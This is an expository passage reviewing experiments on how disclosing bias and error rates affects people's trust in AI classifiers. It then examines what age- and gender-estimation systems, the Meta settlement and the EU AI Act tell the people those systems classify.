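Biased results therefore wiped out the good impression of the system's competence, but people who had seen good training labels still said they were more willing to use the system. Chen and Sundar's description of this as a risk of blind trust seems too strong, because the average ratings for affective and behavioural trust were only 2.6 and 3.1, below the middle of the scale. The study also measured behavioural trust only with survey questions, and nobody had to act on the system's advice.

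It is also unclear how much of the fall in cognitive trust was a response to bias. The biased system got two of its four faces wrong and the unbiased one got none wrong, so people had good reason to think the biased system less competent even if they never noticed the racial pattern in its errors. A third system that misread one white and one Black face would have separated the effect of bias from the effect of making more errors.

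Four faces are weak evidence of bias. If a system gets two of the four wrong at random, there is a one in six chance that both mistakes fall on the Black faces. People who saw the biased results rated the system's racial bias at 4.07 out of 7 on average, near the middle of the scale, which seems sensible given such weak evidence. Those who saw the unbiased results gave an average rating of 1.70.

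People are much worse at noticing bias in the training data itself. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three more experiments with a system of this kind, with 769 participants in total. In one version, nearly all the happy training faces were white and nearly all the sad ones were Black, so the system could learn to treat race as a sign of mood. Most participants didn't notice any bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Black participants were more likely to notice it, mostly when the unhappy faces were Black.

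These experiments suggest that people are reassured by signs of diversity but often aren't alarmed when it is visibly lacking. If so, a developer who describes the training data will tend to gain trust whether or not the data warrants it.

### Clearer explanations of an unfair loan model

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that information about a biased model can also lower trust in it. Their 818 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw a model's advice on whether to give people loans. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

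All participants saw the same seven cases. One case showed two applicants side by side, a man and a woman whose details were otherwise identical, and the model approved only one of them. A chart beside each decision showed which details had counted for or against the applicant. Each participant saw one of six kinds of chart, all taken from popular software tools.

Kaufman and colleagues asked participants what the model would decide, which detail mattered most, and which details pushed the decision towards yes or no. They scored understanding by the number of right answers, and also calculated scores for perceived bias and trust.

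| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The first four displays show how much each detail about the applicant counted toward the prediction. People have to work this out for themselves from the last two, for instance from curves that show how the prediction would change if the applicant were older. People understood those two displays least, and when using them saw the least bias in the model and trusted it most.

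Across the 438 people who saw these displays, the correlation between understanding and trust was −0.28, so understanding accounts for about 8% of the variation in trust. Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits a relationship into a part that runs through some third factor and a part that doesn't. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

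effect through perceived bias = 0.27 × (−2.35) = −0.63

Someone who scored 10 points higher on understanding would trust the model about 6 points less because they saw more bias in it. The remaining direct effect of understanding was 0.05, which could be chance. So understanding the model lowered trust only by revealing that the model was unfair.

This analysis can't establish whether people first saw the model as biased or first distrusted it. They answered the questions about bias and trust together, and someone who disliked the model for any reason might have called it both unfair and untrustworthy. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which they changed one thing at a time. The table gives effect sizes.

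| What changed | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact values added to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| A fairer model, same display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| A busier display, same unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last two rows show the effects of a fairer model and a busier display. The fairer model approved men and women at nearly equal rates, and likewise younger and older people. The busier display added a set of curves for each detail, and Kaufman and colleagues compared it with a simplified version that had no axes. Although the busier display did not make the model fairer, it lowered perceived bias almost as much as the fairer model did and raised trust nearly half as much.

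The evidence for that last effect is weaker than it looks. Only about 75 people saw each version, and with groups of that size an effect of 0.20 could normally arise easily by chance. Kaufman and colleagues report it as highly significant, apparently because they counted each person's seven sets of answers separately. If one person's answers mostly resemble each other, the margin of error is closer to 0.3 either way. The effect of the fairer model on trust would still be larger than this margin, but the effects of the busier display and the exact values might not be.

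Self-interest mattered more than any of these designs. People trusted the model far more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one (effect size 1.26). They also saw less bias in those cases.

Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed more than 160 people four kinds of explanation and found that some made a model seem less fair while others raised confidence in its fairness. The kinds also differed in whether they exposed unfairness across the whole model or in a single case.

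### Choosing between fairness and profit

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues asked people to choose which of two models should invest their money, and treated the choice as a sign of trust instead of collecting trust ratings. One model earned the same return for men and women, and the other earned more on average but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women.

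In the first experiment, 1,326 people made 48 such choices each. Women chose the fair model 48.7% of the time and men 35.9%. The difference remained whichever gender the biased model favoured. These are the results for people investing their own money:

| The biased model favours... | Women choosing the fair model | Men choosing the fair model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| their own gender | 26.1% | 17.3% |
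| the other gender | 68.5% | 49.6% |

Both women and men chose the fair model much less often when the biased model favoured their own gender. The direction of the bias had less effect on their choices when they invested for a client whose gender they didn't know.

Self-interest can't explain some of the choices. In certain rounds, a participant's own gender would earn the same from either model, while the other gender would earn more from the biased one. In these rounds, men chose the biased model 69.3% of the time and women chose it 41.4% of the time.

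People chose the fair model more often when they read the returns as text (49.8%) than when they saw bar charts (34.8%). Gaba and colleagues suggest that people who read numbers tend to calculate the difference between men and women, while people who see bars notice the tallest one, which shows the largest profit. But in a second experiment, with 410 people and several versions of each format, the result was slightly reversed (41.0% for text and 42.7% for bars). They argue that the two experiments aren't comparable because the second tested only two sizes of bias. That may be right, but designers still can't count on text to make people care more about fairness.

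A direct warning had a clearer effect. In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, sometimes with the sentence "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the models. They chose the fair model 38.0% of the time without a warning and 54.2% of the time when the warning was above the biased model. When the warning was above the fair model, they chose that model 25.4% of the time, even though its chart showed equal returns for men and women.

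The false warning was nearly as effective as the true one. A written warning can therefore help developers who want people to notice a bias, as long as someone has checked that the wording is accurate. The result also suggests that many people will believe a sentence about fairness over the figures printed below it.

These choices measure how much people value equal treatment against profit, not trust in the sense of believing that a model is right. A man who picks the biased model because it pays men more may understand it perfectly, so the experiment can't show whether people overestimate a model. Participants also risked nothing, because they received the same payment whatever they chose.

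### When lower trust is an improvement

A fall in trust is a success only if people trusted the model more than it deserved. The bar exam model clearly didn't deserve trust, because more than half of its "fail" predictions were wrong and its "pass" predictions told people nothing beyond the fact that nearly everyone passes. Information about this model is therefore useful if it leads people to ignore the predictions and harmful if it leads people to follow them more.

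The loan model is a harder case because people trusted the fairer version more, although it was right 79.0% of the time and the unfair version 81.4%. Their trust moved slightly in the wrong direction if trust means expecting correct predictions, but it may well have moved in the right one if trust means being willing to let the model decide about people. Kaufman and colleagues' trust score can't separate the two, because it adds answers about the model's accuracy to answers about letting it decide on loans.

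A gender classifier shows the problem in numbers. The invented one from the start of this subject was right for 70% of women over 50 and about 88% of everyone else. Suppose a user assumes that 95 of every 100 labels are right for everybody, and then reads about the errors. Here are three ways the user might respond:

| The user now believes... | Women over 50 | Everyone else | Average gap from the truth |
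| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 right for everybody (before reading) | 25 too high | 7 too high | 9 |
| 75 for women over 50, 90 for everyone else | 5 too high | 2 too high | 2 |
| 80 for everybody | 10 too high | 8 too low | 8 |
| 50 for everybody | 20 too low | 38 too low | 36 |

The average covers 100 women over 50 and 900 other people, as in the original test. Trust falls in all three cases, but only the first response is a clear success. The second replaces one error with another, and the third is severe undertrust. On a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", all three would show as drops, and the worst response would look like the strongest effect.

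If studies asked people how many labels out of 100 are right for each group, researchers could at least compare the answers with the classifier's actual accuracy.

Ratings can also differ from behaviour, as they did in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment. Gaba and colleagues cite research that found only a weak correlation between people's self-reports and their behaviour.

Measuring behaviour doesn't help, though, if researchers only count how often people agree with the AI, without considering whether it is right. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

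A more useful test would compare a good model with a bad one, each with and without the information. Good information should widen the gap in trust between the two models.

Chen and Sundar's 2023 experiment comes closest to this design. Among people who found the training data credible, cognitive trust was 5.75 for the unbiased system and 3.66 for the biased one, a gap of 2.1 points. Among those who didn't, it was 4.61 and 3.53, a gap of 1.1. On this measure, people shown good training labels still trusted the biased system less, and the labels raised trust mainly in the system that went on to perform well.

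### Why some information reassured and some alarmed

What the information revealed seems to matter much more than the size of the bias, which does not explain the opposite results. The bar exam model was the most biased, yet most of its users never mentioned race or gender as a problem. Kaufman and colleagues' clearer charts showed how much sex had counted in each decision. Correll and colleagues left this out, along with every other figure that would have revealed the model's bias.

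Adding detail is also different from adding clarity, and the two studies agree better when these changes are considered separately. People saw more bias when Kaufman and colleagues added exact values to hard-to-read curves, but less when the researchers added more curves to a display that people already understood. The second result resembles the one for the bar exam model, where extra charts and profiles gave people more to look at and less reason to think about race.

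Participants also differed in whether they could see the unfairness for themselves. A happy face labelled "sad" is an obvious mistake, and a man and a woman with identical details should get the same loan decision. In the bar exam study, participants never learned who had really passed, so they couldn't tell a wrong "fail" from a correct one.

Differences in what the studies measured may explain some of the remaining differences in their results. Correll and colleagues counted agreement and asked for ratings, Kaufman and colleagues used only ratings, and Gaba and colleagues recorded choices with a profit attached. Participants' personal stake also varied. The loan questions asked people to imagine the model deciding about them, while the bar exam questions were about strangers.

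Trust in a gender classifier would then depend largely on whether the user sees its overall accuracy or its accuracy for each group. Microsoft's 2017 classifier was 93.7% accurate overall, the same as the bar exam model, but misclassified about a fifth of darker-skinned women. A user who saw only the overall figure would be in a similar position to the people who rated a model fairer after learning its accuracy, even though it failed every Black man. I would expect the group figures to lower that user's trust, as the clearer loan charts did, but no experiment has yet compared lay users shown the overall figure with those shown group figures for the same face classifier.

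## What age and gender classifiers in use tell the people they classify

An adult mistaken for a child by an age check usually learns the decision and how to contest it, but not the system's confidence in that decision or its error rate. Both figures often exist, but they mostly go to software developers, regulators and the companies that run the checks. A determined user can find some error rates on a US government website.

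### How far off the age estimates are

The website belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests developers' age-estimation algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The photographs come with recorded ages, so NIST compares each estimate with the person's real age rather than how old they look.

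NIST mainly reports the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimate and the real age. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that the best algorithm's error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. When NIST announced those results, it noted that errors were almost always larger for female faces.

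The gap in age-estimation error between women and men persists in some of the latest results for new algorithms. ROC (2026), an American developer, reports that NIST measured its algorithm's error at 2.9 years for women born in West Africa and 2.5 years for men born there. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that the lowest error of any algorithm for South Asian women in February 2026 was also 2.5 years. Developers can report a lower error by choosing which group and photographs to cite. For example, Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* gives an error of 1.71 years for the British company Yoti, but this is for white men aged 18 to 30 in the sharper photographs.

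Hanaoka and colleagues warn that the mean error is the wrong measure for age checks, because differences of only half a year or so can hide how many people's ages an algorithm greatly overestimates. The false positive rate reflects these large errors, since here it is the share of underage people whose estimated age is high enough to pass. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives an extreme case from NIST's first round, with a pass mark of 25. One algorithm passed 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. A 17-year-old passes only if his age is overestimated by at least eight years, so the algorithm made an error at least that large for most of the West African men.

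Error rates also depend on a person's real age. One algorithm was about fifteen times as likely to mistake a 20-year-old for 25 as to mistake a 14-year-old for 25. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has noted that far fewer systems can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can tell adults from minors.

Age estimates vary even between photos of the same person. NIST ran the first six algorithms on the self-portraits of an artist who has photographed himself nearly every day since 2000. All six overestimated his age by about five years on average, and even the most consistent algorithm's estimates had a standard deviation of more than two years from day to day. If an adult's estimates average 26 with a standard deviation of two years, that person will fail a check with a pass mark of 25 on about three days in ten.

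Anybody can look up these error rates. NIST (2026) publishes a report card for each algorithm, with charts by age, sex and six regions of birth. But Hanaoka and colleagues wrote the main report for policymakers, developers and companies choosing an algorithm. To use it, a person being classified would have to know which algorithm and version the website runs and what pass mark it has set. They would also have to assume that results from official photographs hold for a phone selfie. Singal (2026) points out in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the order of the algorithms changes with the age range, demographic group, image resolution and pass mark, so there is no single ranking to consult instead.

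### How a safety margin creates extra checks

Because the estimates are imprecise, services set the pass mark above the legal age. For a legal age of 18, the usual pass mark is 25, known as Challenge 25. Anyone who appears younger must prove their age another way, such as with an identity document or credit card.

A simple model shows what the margin costs. Suppose an algorithm has a mean absolute error of 3 years, and its errors follow a bell curve centred on the real age. The standard deviation is then 3 × √(π/2), or about 3.76 years, and the chance that the check stops somebody is:

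chance of being stopped = Φ((pass mark − real age) / 3.76)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. For a 30-year-old and a pass mark of 25, the value is −5 / 3.76 = −1.33, and 9% of the curve lies below that. Other ages and pass marks give:

| Pass mark | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds stopped | 25-year-olds stopped | 30-year-olds stopped | 35-year-olds stopped |
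| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 (no margin) | 40% | 30% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 22 | 9% | 70% | 21% | 2% | under 1% |
| 25 | 2% | 91% | 50% | 9% | under 1% |
| 31 | under 1% | over 99% | 94% | 60% | 14% |

Without a margin, the check would be nearly useless for 17-year-olds. With a pass mark of 25, it stops nine out of ten 20-year-olds, most of whom it hasn't misjudged, since it stops even a customer whose age it correctly estimates as 20. The sentence "We ask everyone who looks under 25 for proof of age" would explain to her why she was stopped, which an error rate wouldn't do.

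NIST's measurements show the same trade-off. Rijo reports that raising the pass mark from 25 to 31 cut one algorithm's false positive rate from 2.9% to 0.3% but raised the share of adults it wrongly stopped from 8.2% to 19.9%. Better algorithms ease the trade-off. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 in May 2026 was 1.7%, plus or minus a percentage point.

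The model's bell curve is centred on the real age, so it understates the errors of some algorithms. If an algorithm tends to overestimate the age of one group, a margin that works for everyone else will let many of that group's teenagers through. If it tends to underestimate a group's age, adults in that group will have to show their documents more often and until a later age.

### What a misjudged adult sees

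When OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the system estimated whether a user was under 18 from signals such as how long the account had existed and what times of day it was used. Adults misclassified as minors got a more restricted version of ChatGPT. They could lift the restrictions by proving their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, for instance with a selfie. OpenAI's announcement didn't describe showing users an estimated age, confidence score or error rate. A misclassified adult could therefore end up relying on a second estimate, based on their face, without knowing the error rate of either.

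Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, looks for underage users in a similar way, by searching text, photographs and videos for clues to a person's age. If it decides that a user may be too young to have an account, it deactivates the account and asks for proof of age, then deletes the account if no proof arrives. Biometric Update reports that a user who disputes the judgement can verify their age with Yoti. The notice from Meta that Biometric Update quotes contains only a request for proof.

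More adults are likely to be asked to prove their age. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, TikTok and Roblox are also increasing their efforts to identify users who are children, and that adults may have to show they are over 18.

The missing figures wouldn't be hard to produce. According to Ofcom's guidance, a face-based age estimate normally comes with a range, such as 25 give or take 2 years, which is roughly equivalent to a confidence score for a gender label. An adult misjudged as too young could use the estimate and its range to decide what to do next. If the estimate is 24 and the threshold is 25, another photograph may well succeed. If the estimate is 13, something has probably gone wrong with the picture, or the algorithm handles faces like hers badly, and she would do better to use an identity document instead.

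However, services have a plausible reason to hide the age estimate. A 16-year-old who can see it can change the lighting or put on make-up and see whether the estimate rises. Showing error rates for whole groups carries much less of this risk, because users can't learn from them how their last attempt went.

### What Meta's settlement limits, and who finds out

In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit in which most US states accused it of designing its apps in ways that harmed children's mental health. PPC Land (2026) reports that a federal judge entered the judgment on 26 August and that it took effect the next day. Meta now has to assess the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in those states.

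EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, quotes the accuracy clauses, which cap the share of minors whom a check may pass as adults. The clauses are looser for methods that Meta develops itself, so press summaries and EFF's own summary are only partly right in giving the caps as 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17.

| Method | Deadline | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
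| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed from another company | August 2027 | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | August 2027 | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | August 2028 | 5% | 10% |

None of these deadlines has arrived yet. The caps also leave out minors who trick the check, for example by holding up an older sibling's face. New York's rules, by contrast, add inconclusive results to the false positives and separately require platforms to detect 98% of attempts to get round the check, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The same algorithm, tested on the same teenagers, could therefore have a 3% error rate under one set of rules and a higher rate under the other.

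The agreement does not cap how many adults Meta may treat as minors. In the simple model above, a pass mark of 22 would meet the limits for licensed methods, but it would also stop 70% of 20-year-olds and 21% of 25-year-olds. Meta could pass the other people it assesses without breaching the agreement.

Adults misclassified as teenagers get a teenager's account, which blocks most use after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers can have these limits loosened by linking their account to a parent's, but this doesn't help a misclassified adult. New users whose age Meta hasn't assessed within 14 days also face restrictions, whatever age they gave. Error rates won't include these users, because Meta hasn't misjudged their age.

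The settlement clauses that EFF quotes don't require Meta to tell users the error rates. Meta must give people who say it has mistaken them for minors a "Clear and Conspicuous" way to appeal, and must tell them the outcome and "a basis for the decision". That basis could include the estimated age or the system's confidence, but a sentence such as "you appear to be under 18" might also satisfy the clause. Meta must test its methods every year, and an independent auditor will report regularly and can take concerns to the states' attorneys general. The California Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), promises "robust" age checks but gives no error figures.

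Publishing the caps would do little for an adult misjudged as a minor, because the caps cover minors who pass as adults. If 900 of every 1,000 account holders are adults, and Meta's checks pass 7% of the minors and misjudge 5% of the adults, the checks will label 93 minors and 45 adults as minors. About a third of the people with that label would then be adults. Someone deciding whether to appeal, or a support worker deciding how sceptically to read the appeal, would want to know that proportion. It depends on the error rate for adults, which the settlement does not specify.

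### Confidence scores for developers, and a test of them

Developers get much more information than the people classified. Amazon Rekognition, one of the services in Owens and colleagues' audit, returns a confidence score with every gender label and a likely age range for every face. Amazon advises developers to take the score into account, and gives 99% as the threshold for sensitive cases. Its developer guide recommends against using the gender labels for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. The developer decides whether to show any of this to the person in the photograph.

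Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested how well the 99% threshold works for a group usually left out of accuracy tests. They ran 200 photographs of people with Down syndrome from the web and 200 of other people from a celebrity photo collection through Rekognition and Clarifai, another commercial service. Each set had equal numbers of males and females.

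Both services got the gender right for only 85% of the males with Down syndrome. For other males, Rekognition was right 94% of the time and Clarifai 97%. Rekognition made no mistakes at all on the females with Down syndrome. From the percentages that Rondina and colleagues report, one can work out roughly what the threshold did for the 100 males with Down syndrome:

| Rekognition's confidence | Right | Wrong |
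| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% or more | 66 | about 5 |
| Below 99% | about 19 | about 10 |

Following this advice helps, since a developer who has a person review every label below 99% would catch about 10 of the 15 mistakes. But about 5 of the 71 labels above the threshold (7%) were also wrong, when calibrated scores that high should be wrong at most 1% of the time. A developer who reads "99%" literally would trust these labels too much, and a lay user shown the same number would have even less reason to doubt it.

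The threshold also sends more people with Down syndrome for review. About 29 of the 100 males with the condition fell below it, compared with at most 10 of the 100 other males. A rule that looks the same for everybody therefore causes people with Down syndrome far more delay and trouble, much as a pass mark of 25 does for young adults.

Some of the difference may have other causes. Among males with Down syndrome, the services got gender wrong only for children and teenagers, whose gender is probably harder to see. Among people whose age was known, 42 of 130 in the Down syndrome set were under 20, compared with 40 of 200 in the other set. Rondina and colleagues also chose some of the best pictures from the celebrity collection for comparison. They first presented the work in 2023, and both services may have changed since.

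Among the study's adults aged 20 or over, Clarifai assigned 22 of the 88 with Down syndrome to an age band below 20, but only 2 of the 160 without it. The adults with Down syndrome were younger on average, which explains only part of the gap. Among people in their twenties, the service put 17 of 51 with Down syndrome in a younger band, and 2 of 25 without. If age checks make the same mistake, they will put adults with Down syndrome in children's accounts more often than other adults. Those adults couldn't learn this from NIST's report cards, which divide people by age, sex and region of birth but not by disability.

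### What EU law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, a warning that a classifier is in use and information about its accuracy go to different people.

| Who must inform whom | About what | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation using the classifier informs the people exposed to it | That the system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| The company supplying a high-risk classifier informs the organisation using it | Its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups | 2 December 2027 |

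The first duty covers "biometric categorisation", which means assigning people to categories such as sex or age using their faces, voices or other biometric data. The notice must be clear, and people must get it by the time they are first exposed to the system. A shop could probably comply with a sign at the till that reads "This camera estimates your age". The duty does not require the shop to add that the estimate is often wrong, or for which people. It exempts lawful systems that detect or investigate crimes, and categorisation that is a technically necessary part of another service.

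Age prediction based on chat habits, as in ChatGPT, probably falls outside this duty, because the time of day someone writes is hardly biometric data. If so, the law would require a notice for a face scan but not for a behavioural guess with the same consequences for the user, although data protection law may still require some explanation.

The second duty applies only to systems that the Act counts as high-risk. These include biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics. EU law protects people from discrimination by age and sex, so many gender and age classifiers probably qualify. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for this duty as well, but amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 postponed it by sixteen months. (Using biometric data to infer an individual's race has been mostly illegal since February 2025.)

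Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limitations and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much. A shop assistant who makes the final decision about a customer's age could come under this rule, and would then have a claim to the kind of information tested in the experiments on error notes. The customer may learn that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about her, and in serious cases she can ask for an explanation of its role, but the Act doesn't give her a right to the error rate for people like her.

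### Why practice says little about trust

Differences in trust between services that reveal more and services that reveal less are hard to attribute to disclosure, because the services also differ in other ways, including their reputation, the consequences of a mistake and how easy it is to appeal. Complaints also come mostly from people whom a check has stopped. A fall in appeals after a platform began to publish its error rates could mean that users had come to trust the check, or that they had concluded that appealing was pointless.

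Platforms could fairly easily test whether disclosing an age check's error rate helps adults who are wrongly stopped. When a check stops someone, the platform could decide at random whether to show only the request for proof of age or to add a sentence on how many adults the check stops by mistake. It could then compare how many people in each group prove they are adults and how many give up. The documents would show whether the people who sent them were adults, but the platform would not know the ages of those who sent none. No platform appears to have published such a test.

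No one seems to have surveyed users about what they think the error rates are, either. Without knowing this, nobody can predict whether the real figures would reassure or alarm them. Researchers could ask users, "Out of 100 people aged 17, how many would this check let through as adults?" and compare the answers with the results of the platform's own annual test.
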